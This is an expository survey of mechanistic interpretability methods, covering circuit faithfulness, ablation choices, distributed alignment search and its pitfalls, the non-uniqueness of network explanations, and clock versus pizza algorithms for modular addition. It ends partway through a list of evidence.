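Many studies of language models test the more limited claim that a certain circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. A much-studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) summarise its central steps in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. This signal mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to attend to the other name and copy that name to the output.

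The usual score for this task is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. It averages about 3.5 in GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, researchers ablate the rest of the model, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the particular input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

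(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(*C*) is the score with only the circuit intact, *m*(*M*) is the score of the whole model, and *m*(∅) is the score with everything ablated. If these were 2.8, 3.5 and 0, faithfulness would be 80%. A second score, completeness, comes from ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it can do the task.

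There is no universal pass mark. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) requires 85% and reports values above 100% as overshoot. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also measures the share of connections in the circuit and compares each circuit with 100 random sets of the same size. All 75 circuits did better than every random set, but that is a fairly easy test for a circuit found by searching.

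A faithful circuit shows which parts of a network perform a task, but not what algorithm they carry out. Geiger and colleagues show that the faithfulness test corresponds to a causal model with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the rest of the network is intact. The indirect object circuit would be equally faithful whether its heads remove repeated names or record the order of the names. The positional signal favours the second description, but that evidence comes from studying the heads individually.

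### The choice of ablation

Replacement values can be zeros, averages over a dataset, activations from another input, or constants chosen to do the least damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network.

In the hand-built network, suppose that *a* = *b* in 90% of the test inputs, and the other 10% are split evenly between 1, 0 and 0, 1. We ablate the two units that hold *P*:

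| Replacement for the two units | What the network then treats *P* as | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | always "true" | 90% |
| Their averages, 0.05 and 0.05 | always "false" | 10% |
| Values from a random test input | "true" 90% of the time | 82% |

The averages are small but positive, so the network always treats *a* and *b* as different. Someone who used zeros instead might conclude that these units hardly matter.

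Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores can change substantially with the ablation method, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also found this dependence. It evaluates circuits by giving all other connections activations from a corrupted prompt. With average activations instead, circuits for a task about code documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well generally contained most of the model's connections, which left less to ablate.

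The ablation method also affects which parts researchers find. In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when other heads stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how well ablating one head at a time identifies these backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with activations from other prompts, and 0.753 with average activations. A method that looks for heads whose importance rises after others are ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement tried.

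Sometimes the choice of replacement values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition in 100% of cases with each of the three ablation methods tested. Such agreement between methods is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on the replacement values.

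### Dormant pathways

A DAS intervention may also create the variable it seems to find. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that turns a number *x* into the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*) and has the readout (0, 2, 1), so its output is *x*. The first unit doesn't affect the output, because its readout weight is 0. The second unit could affect the output, but it is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

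With base 1 and source 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the source changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying only the component along (1, 1, 0), the diagonal between the first two units, changes the hidden vector to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks like a successful swap of *x*, although the unit that carries *x* hasn't changed.

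Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the indirect object task. They used DAS to learn a direction in the hidden units of GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP, the block that follows attention, for the position of the names. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference and how often it changed the model's prediction to the wrong name, as intended. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

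| What the swap copies | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

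Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway, while the residual-stream direction is one that the model really uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard such directions as a feature of distributed representations. They show that removing the part that the next weights ignore is an unreliable test. Even the third unit in the three-unit network fails it, because the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that changing 4.2% of predictions amounts to finding nothing when the model is 91.6% accurate on the task. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference by arguing that several components often share a job, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

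The three-unit network can't settle the dispute because it is linear, so no basis is special. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the suspicious direction take over the third unit's role. In GPT-2, a similar change would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. The best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view is the −8% from copying the whole MLP state, which includes the learned direction. This made the model slightly more confident in the right name, and Wu and colleagues' objection to the other test doesn't explain it.

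Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To a first approximation, a swap along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by

(*w*·*d*)(Δ·*d*)

For any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w*·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

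In the three-unit network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and *w* is (0, 2, 1). Copying the state only along the diagonal (1, 1, 0) changes the output by 4, copying it along (1, −1, 0) changes it by −4, and copying the third unit changes it by 4. These changes add up to 4, the difference between outputs 1 and 5. The effects of the two diagonals cancel when we copy the whole state, but not when we copy only one of them. Copying along the most effective single direction would change the output by 8.3, more than twice as much as copying the whole state. Training that rewards larger effects favours such directions.

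Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the input. DAS with its usual training objective exceeded this effect on almost all tasks, and its effect was three times as large for film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training DAS to match the effect of switching the input removed most of the excess, so the usual objective caused most of it. Compared with copying the whole state, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 looks somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

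Comparing a swap with copying the whole layer suits tasks in which a successful swap should produce the source input's answer. In hierarchical equality, copying the whole layer would replace *Q* as well as *P*, so its effect is not a limit on the effect of swapping *P* alone.

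## Why one network can be matched to many algorithms

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% strongly supports an algorithm only if rival algorithms would fail the same test. For very small networks, researchers can check this by listing the candidate algorithms and counting how many pass. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network they had trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each.

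### Counting the explanations of a small network

They followed the two routes that researchers usually take. One is to start with the network, find a circuit that does the task by itself, and then work out what the circuit's units compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold the algorithm's variables.

For the first route, they removed units and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fitted a unit's activations and the gates already assigned to its inputs. They found 45,543 complete readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. The true number is higher, because the search ignored gates spread over several units.

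For the second route, they took only two XOR algorithms and tried every group of units as a location for the gates. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, not counting mappings contained in a larger one.

A network with hand-picked weights shows how such numbers can arise. It has one hidden layer with four units:

ReLU(*A* + *B*), ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1), ReLU(*A* − *B*), ReLU(*B* − *A*)

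The output is half the first unit, minus the second, plus half the third and half the fourth. An output above 0.25 counts as 1.

| *A* | *B* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 compute XOR on their own, as (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*). Units 3 and 4 also compute it on their own, as (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*). Of the 15 ways to keep at least one hidden unit, six give a perfect circuit.

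A single unit can also be read in more than one way. Unit 1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. The AND reading fails in the circuit with only units 1 and 2, because two copies of AND don't determine the answer. It is consistent in the full network, because units 3 and 4 already determine the answer.

Interventions are a stricter test than readings. Suppose we run the full network on (1, 0) but copy in unit 3's value from a run on (0, 0). The second recipe predicts that the answer changes to 0, but the output is 0.5, which still counts as 1, because units 1 and 2 do the same job as unit 3. But stricter tests don't guarantee a single mapping, since all 159 mappings in the trained network passed every intervention.

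Méloux and colleagues repeated the count for other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading. The numbers of readings are again underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

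The numbers fell as a network had to compute more gates at once, up to four gates. Beyond that, the change was no longer statistically significant. The numbers probably fell because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for duplicates. This result is hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more tasks but also far more units.

### Larger networks

Nobody can list all the circuits of a large network, but researchers can still find several. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

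*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined small groups of units in three pretrained language models. The models answered two-step questions. For example, answering "Scar" to one question about *The Lion King* requires knowing that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the first step, such as who the main character is. In most cases the model then preferred the answer to that simpler question, such as "Simba". Doing the same with 12 random units never had this effect.

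With 12 units there are only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For some questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was true of 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been unsure of its answer and 4 of the 13 where it had been confident, but Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

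These results from pretrained models concern where an algorithm's variables are located in the network more than which algorithm the network runs. Two separate groups of units may both be able to change an answer because they encode the same variable of the same algorithm.

### The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps

The counts above assign variables to whole units. Alignment maps, which can mix units, allow many more matches. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm has five assumptions:

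1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. From every layer, each possible answer can be reached by some state of that layer, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
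5. The network solves the task.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with hierarchical equality on zeros and ones, which has only 16 possible inputs. Suppose a layer has a different state for each input, and the algorithm has a single intermediate variable *P*, the truth value of *a* = *b*.

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16, and choose new coordinates in which the state for input *i* is (*i*, *i*). Each coordinate by itself now identifies the input.
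2. Let the first coordinate stand for *P*. To read off *P*, look up whether *a* = *b* in the input with that number.
3. Copy the first coordinate from input 13 to input 10. The result is (13, 10), which no input produces by itself, so the map can still assign it to any unused state of the layer.
4. Run the algorithm on input 10 with the value of *P* from input 13. If the answer is "true", assign (13, 10) to a state from which the network answers "true". If it is "false", choose a state from which the network answers "false".
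5. Do the same for the other 239 mixed pairs, with a different state each time.

Every interchange intervention now gives the predicted answer. There are always enough states to choose from, because small changes to a state leave the network's answer the same. When there are infinitely many inputs, the proof relies on there being more real numbers than whole numbers, so a single coordinate can still hold a separate label for each input.

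The map is in effect a lookup table that someone filled in by running the algorithm. The network supplies distinct states and can produce each answer, but the steps between *P* and the answer are in the table. A perfect score under such a map is therefore almost no evidence about the network's own steps.

The second assumption excludes some networks. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality from the first section, the first hidden layer is the same for *a* = *b* = 0 as for *a* = *b* = 1, so the 16 inputs produce only nine states. No alignment map can recover *a* from that layer, so the algorithm that copies *a* cannot match there. Trained networks rarely give different inputs exactly the same state. Sutter and colleagues compared the hidden states of 1,280,000 inputs in a trained network and found no two that were identical. They also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers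 with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

### Learning the maps in practice

Proving that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest maps worked with whole units, the next with rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks, which can compute nonlinear functions but always have an inverse. They measured IIA on data not used to train the maps.

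| Network tested | Algorithm | IIA with a reversible network as the map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, hierarchical equality | *P* and *Q*, or *P* alone | near 100% in all three layers |
| Trained, hierarchical equality | copy of *a* | about 50% |
| Untrained, hierarchical equality | *P* and *Q* | over 80% |
| Untrained Pythia models | order of the names | near 100% |
| Untrained Pythia-410M, new names in the test | order of the names | low |
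| Trained Pythia-410M, new names in the test | order of the names | near 100% |

The layer where a variable seems to be can depend on the type of map. With rotations, the scores for *P* and *Q* dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early in the network. The scores did not drop when the maps were reversible networks.

The most damaging result is that Sutter and colleagues could match untrained networks to an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. These networks cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and nobody would say that their random weights run the algorithm. The smallest Pythia models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task even after full training. They could still be matched to the algorithm, but less well than before training.

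The algorithm that copies *a* is the only one that clearly failed to match a trained network. With the usual 1,280,000 training examples, the IIA was no higher than 55% even on the training data. With only 1,000 examples, it rose above 99% on those examples. Inputs with the same values of *P* and *Q* also had very similar states. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair with different values was 0.015 apart. Sutter and colleagues infer that the states still contain the information about *a*, but that their reversible network was too small to hold such a complicated table.

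### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers have met this problem before. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science can tell us only about the structure of the external world, the pattern of relations between things, not what the things or relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about that world. If we may choose the relations freely, any collection with enough members has any structure we like. Six pebbles, for example, have the structure of any family of six. We can write a different family member's name on each pebble and say that one pebble is "above" another if the first name belongs to a parent of the second. The claim that the pebbles have this structure therefore means only that there are at least six of them.

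The theorem on alignment maps depends on similar counting. The network must have enough distinct states to serve as labels and enough spare states to hold the right answers.

Hilary Putnam applied the idea to computers in 1988. His theorem, which *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes, states that every ordinary open physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton that has no input or output. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, and a rock warms slowly in the sun, so that its physical state is different in each of four successive minutes. If we define "A" as the rock's state in the first or third minute and "B" as its state in the second or fourth, the rock goes through A, B, A, B.

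David Chalmers answered in 1996 that this mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A real implementation must also behave correctly in other situations, such as a different starting state or input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a videotape, which can pass through the same sequence of states as a person's life without computing anything. Chalmers also required the automaton's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the physical system.

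Causal abstraction meets the first of these demands, since it tests what happens when someone changes a variable, so it was supposed to withstand Putnam's argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of that argument because it defeats causal abstraction.

Chalmers's requirement of separate parts could still block the theorem. Under an alignment map, the "part" that stands for *P* is a coordinate that may depend on every unit in the layer. If *P* had to occupy its own group of units, the proof would fail, but researchers would also have to reject many matches they now accept, such as the one for hierarchical equality that Geiger and colleagues found only after a rotation. It is difficult to state a requirement that allows the rotation but rules out the lookup table.

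### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, this worked very well. The task combines three equality judgements, *E*, *F* and *G*, and there are two natural algorithms for it:

- (*E* AND *F*) OR (*F* AND *G*)
- *F* AND (*E* OR *G*)

The two algorithms always give the same answer, by the distributive law. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew the right explanation for each network in advance. They then tested both algorithms on each network, in the layer where they had placed the algorithm's variables. When they used rotations to match the algorithms to the networks, the right algorithm had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in both networks, while the wrong one had about 75% in one and 65% in the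 other. When they used reversible neural networks instead of rotations, the wrong algorithms also scored close to 100%.

This test favours linear maps, however, because the training had put each variable in its own group of units. When a network had learned the task without such help, the second algorithm scored higher with rotations, especially in later layers. With small reversible networks as maps, the first algorithm came close to 100%, but the second never reached that level in the second layer. A researcher might therefore favour one algorithm when allowing only rotations and the other when allowing slightly more complex maps.

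Some networks represent variables in ways that a linear map misses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that encode each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. They know of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. For such models, allowing only linear maps is a reasonable working assumption about the network, but it does not follow from the definition of an algorithm.

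Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a language model with one direction for the gender of a sentence's subject and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can make the model appear to follow an absurd algorithm that uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", even though the model doesn't do this.

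Suppose the state has two coordinates. The first, *g*, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second, *s*, makes the verb "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. All the test sentences have singular subjects, with *s* = −1. We can also describe the same states by *u* = *g* and *v* = *s* − 2*g*. This map is linear, and we can recover *s* as *v* + 2*u*.

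| Base | Source | *u* and *v* before the swap | *u* and *v* after copying *u* | New *s* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | are |
| woman | man | 1, −3 | −1, −3 | −5 | is |

Whenever the two subjects differ in gender, the swap gives the verb that the absurd algorithm predicts. The map connects a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that controls the output, even though the network itself never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and found one for this task in Pythia-1B. They proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and the other direction controls the output strongly enough. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

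The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case. In general, the direction that controls the output may be one that the model uses all the time for something else.

A parasite feature is easy to recognise when the algorithm is absurd, but a plausible algorithm can have one too. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to find this variable with rotations failed. Sutter and colleagues found an apparent match after they allowed the map to stretch and skew just two of the rotated coordinates.

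They then deleted those two coordinates from the model's state, and accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after deleting two random coordinates. One direction in the pair separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other moved the answer up or down by ten. The small drop in accuracy suggests that the model hardly depends on the supposed carry variable for addition, although language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model could also still carry the one somewhere else. The result suggests that researchers who find a high IIA with a linear map should then test whether the network depends on the variable.

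### Penalising complex maps

Instead of allowing only linear maps, one could allow all maps and penalize a match for the complexity of its map. There is some evidence that this complexity is informative. As Pythia-410M got better at indirect object identification, which it begins to learn at around training step 3,000, simpler maps were enough to match it to the algorithm. A reversible network with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

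A sensible report would therefore give the IIA for maps of several sizes, along with an untrained network's scores. But there is no rule for deciding how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an earlier debate about probes, small models that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can itself learn to compute the variable, so a high score doesn't show that the network has computed it. Researchers proposed several ways to correct for this, such as testing how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but never agreed on one.

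A complexity penalty also doesn't rule out many of the rival explanations of the XOR network. They need no complicated map, because each gate is a range of activations in a few units. Méloux and colleagues point out that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help much either. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit.

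### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

A lookup table has no entries for inputs that its maker never saw, which suggests testing a match on new inputs. The experiment with unseen names shows that this can work. When Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the untrained Pythia-410M to the algorithm. The trained model still matched almost perfectly when the map was a reversible network, and fairly well when it was a rotation. In their discussion they mention only that the map fails to generalise, but in their appendix results it fails only for the untrained model.

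It matters how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. An untrained network scored over 80% on hierarchical equality with test inputs that the map had not seen, but those inputs were random vectors from the same range as the training inputs, and a flexible map can learn to handle that whole range. The wrong algorithms for the distributive-law task also passed on new inputs of this kind.

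Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* whether a match on familiar inputs can predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar ones. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The familiar version gives prices in dollars, and an unfamiliar one uses lira. The currency shouldn't matter to a model that simply compares numbers, but the model makes more mistakes with lira.

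Their best method first uses distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find the coordinates for the algorithm's main variable. For each new input, it then does the following:

1. Run the model on the new input and record its answer and the values of those coordinates.
2. Copy the values into runs on many familiar inputs that the model has answered correctly.
3. Check how strongly these runs now favour the answer that the model gave to the new input.

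If they strongly favour the answer, it probably came from the usual variable, and the method predicts that it is right. If they don't, the model may have reached it another way. Across five tasks, the method scored an average of 13.84% higher at telling right answers from wrong ones than earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on activations chosen without causal tests.

This is good evidence that the variables are more than artefacts of the data used to find them. It is weaker evidence for any particular algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tested only one accepted algorithm for each task. Two algorithms that share the same variables but use them differently could predict the mistakes equally well. Choosing between them requires new inputs or interventions for which their predictions differ.

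### Accepting several explanations

One can also deny that a network must have a single right explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the network. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. They also suggest that Makelov and colleagues' dispute with Wu and colleagues about dormant pathways depended partly on such goals, since a direction that reliably controls the output is useful even if the network doesn't normally use it.

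The comparison with mechanics holds only for explanations that agree in every case of interest, such as two descriptions of one algorithm in different coordinates. It does not hold for the two XOR recipes, because they respond differently to a stuck gate. A researcher can switch an answer from "Scar" to "Simba" using either of two separate groups of units, but to predict the effect of removing part of the network, they need to know whether the network uses both groups.

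On the pragmatic view, then, which algorithm a network uses depends on which predictions we want, so the view alone doesn't settle the question. Méloux and colleagues also chose their rival explanations to rule out an easy form of pluralism. The explanations all cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so they cannot coexist the way a chemical and a physical description of water can.

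### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two steps. An invertible function first translates the network's states into new variables, which are then grouped so that each group stands for one variable of the algorithm. Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed. If every invertible function is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this conclusion, though most people find it absurd.

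Their reason, as with the doubtful circuit in the first section, is that such a match gives full control over the algorithm's variables and lets us change one without changing the others. This would be about as much as we could want if we cared about only one network, one fixed set of inputs and one moment in time.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three reasons why we nearly always want more than that. We see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, we want to know how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no exact boundaries. A match explains something when it helps with these problems. A translation foreign to the system is unlikely to help, so they see a reason to prefer linear maps where networks tend to use linear representations, and other maps where networks don't.

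The same reasoning applies to imperfect matches. Suppose a network follows the algorithm with *P* and *Q* except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as equal. It perfectly implements a modified algorithm that includes this mistake. We may still prefer the original algorithm because it is simpler, is likely to predict more, and, unlike the modified one, lets us call the network's answer a mistake. On this view, the algorithm with the highest IIA isn't always the best explanation.

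*Parasite Features* uses the word "faithful" for a match that reflects the network's own computation, and doesn't count a parasite feature as faithful even though it passes the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard would call the same match an implementation that explains little. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it affects how much a claim of implementation conveys. If "implements" has the minimal meaning, saying that a network implements an algorithm conveys hardly more than that the network solves the task and is large enough. The claim becomes informative once it specifies the class of maps and the range of inputs. It should also specify the location of each variable, since, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where a variable is represented.

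Part of the argument rests on a mistaken summary of experiments by Sutter and colleagues. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the required manipulations strikingly difficult to identify, and that the manipulations "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. In most cases, though, reversible networks did learn near-perfect maps, including for two of the three hierarchical equality algorithms, both distributive-law algorithms, and indirect object identification in trained and untrained models. The summary is accurate only for the algorithm that copies *a*, the untrained model with unseen names, and one of five retrained copies of Pythia-410M.

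In these experiments, training usually succeeded even when the map was far-fetched, so researchers can't rely on failed training to warn them. The main argument still holds, because it depends on whether a match extends to new inputs rather than on whether the map can be learned. For example, the map learned for the untrained Pythia model worked for familiar names but was useless for new ones.

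## Whether networks that add modulo n use one algorithm or several

An alignment map can supply steps that the network itself never takes. If the network is small enough, researchers can read its steps from the weights without a map. The best-studied case is modular addition, which adds two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *n* − 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by *n*. For *n* = 113 there are 12,769 inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on every one. They still disagree about whether all networks that learn the task use the same algorithm.

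### Numbers on a circle

Networks that have learned modular addition often place the numbers on circles. The embedding of *a* then contains the two coordinates

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*

The whole number *k* is the frequency of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart. With *k* = 5 they are 150 degrees apart, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

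On a circle, adding *b* means turning by *b*'s angle, and sums of *n* or more wrap around automatically. But a network has only the coordinates of the two points, and it can combine them in more than one way. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described a procedure that adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that procedure the clock and described a second one, the pizza, that averages the points.

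### The clock

The clock gets the coordinates of the summed angle from products of the old coordinates:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The logit for each possible answer *c* is the inner product of this vector with (cos *wc*, sin *wc*). It equals cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

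For 10 + 5 modulo 12 with *k* = 1, the number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.50, −0.87), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.50). The formulas give (0, 1), which is at 90 degrees, the position of 3. The logit for 3 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours, 2 and 4, are 0.87.

### The pizza

The average of the two points is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The average of the two points lies at half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre is the absolute value of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). For 10 and 5, whose angles sum to 450 degrees, the average is (−0.18, −0.18), which is at 225 degrees and 0.26 from the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre. The points nearer to that line than to any other sum's line form two opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

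The network still has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The logit for *c* is then approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The pizza algorithm's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. For 10 + 5 modulo 12, the logit for 3 is 0.26 and the logits for 2 and 4 are 0.22, so the pizza algorithm gives the right answer with about a quarter of the clock's margin.

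| | 10 + 5 | 10 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two numbers | 300° and 150° | 300° and 120° |
| Clock: summed vector | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.87) |
| Clock: logit of the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza: average | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: logit of the right answer | 0.26 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails for 10 + 4 modulo 12 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre. The average of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is 8 instead of 2. In both cases, the algorithm gives every answer a logit of zero.

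Other frequencies usually help, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. On a twelve-hour clock, they don't help enough to add 10 and 4. These numbers are opposite at every odd frequency, and at every even frequency 2 and 8 share a position, so the network can't tell whether the answer is 2 or 8. With a prime *n*, as in most experiments, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For *n* = 59 and *k* = 1, the average of two numbers that differ by 29 is only 0.03 from the centre.

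### Evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It soon fitted the training pairs, and thousands of steps later it began to get the others right, a delay known as grokking. Their case that the trained network used the clock had several parts:

- **Embeddings.** Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much weight, and the later parts of the network used five of them.
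- **Readout.** The matrix from the hidden units to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The activations along these directions followed cos *w*(*a* + *b*) and sin *w*(*a* + *b*), which explained 93% to 98% of their variance.
- **Units.** For 433 of the 512 hidden units, sines and cosines of one frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variance.
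- **Ablation.** Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

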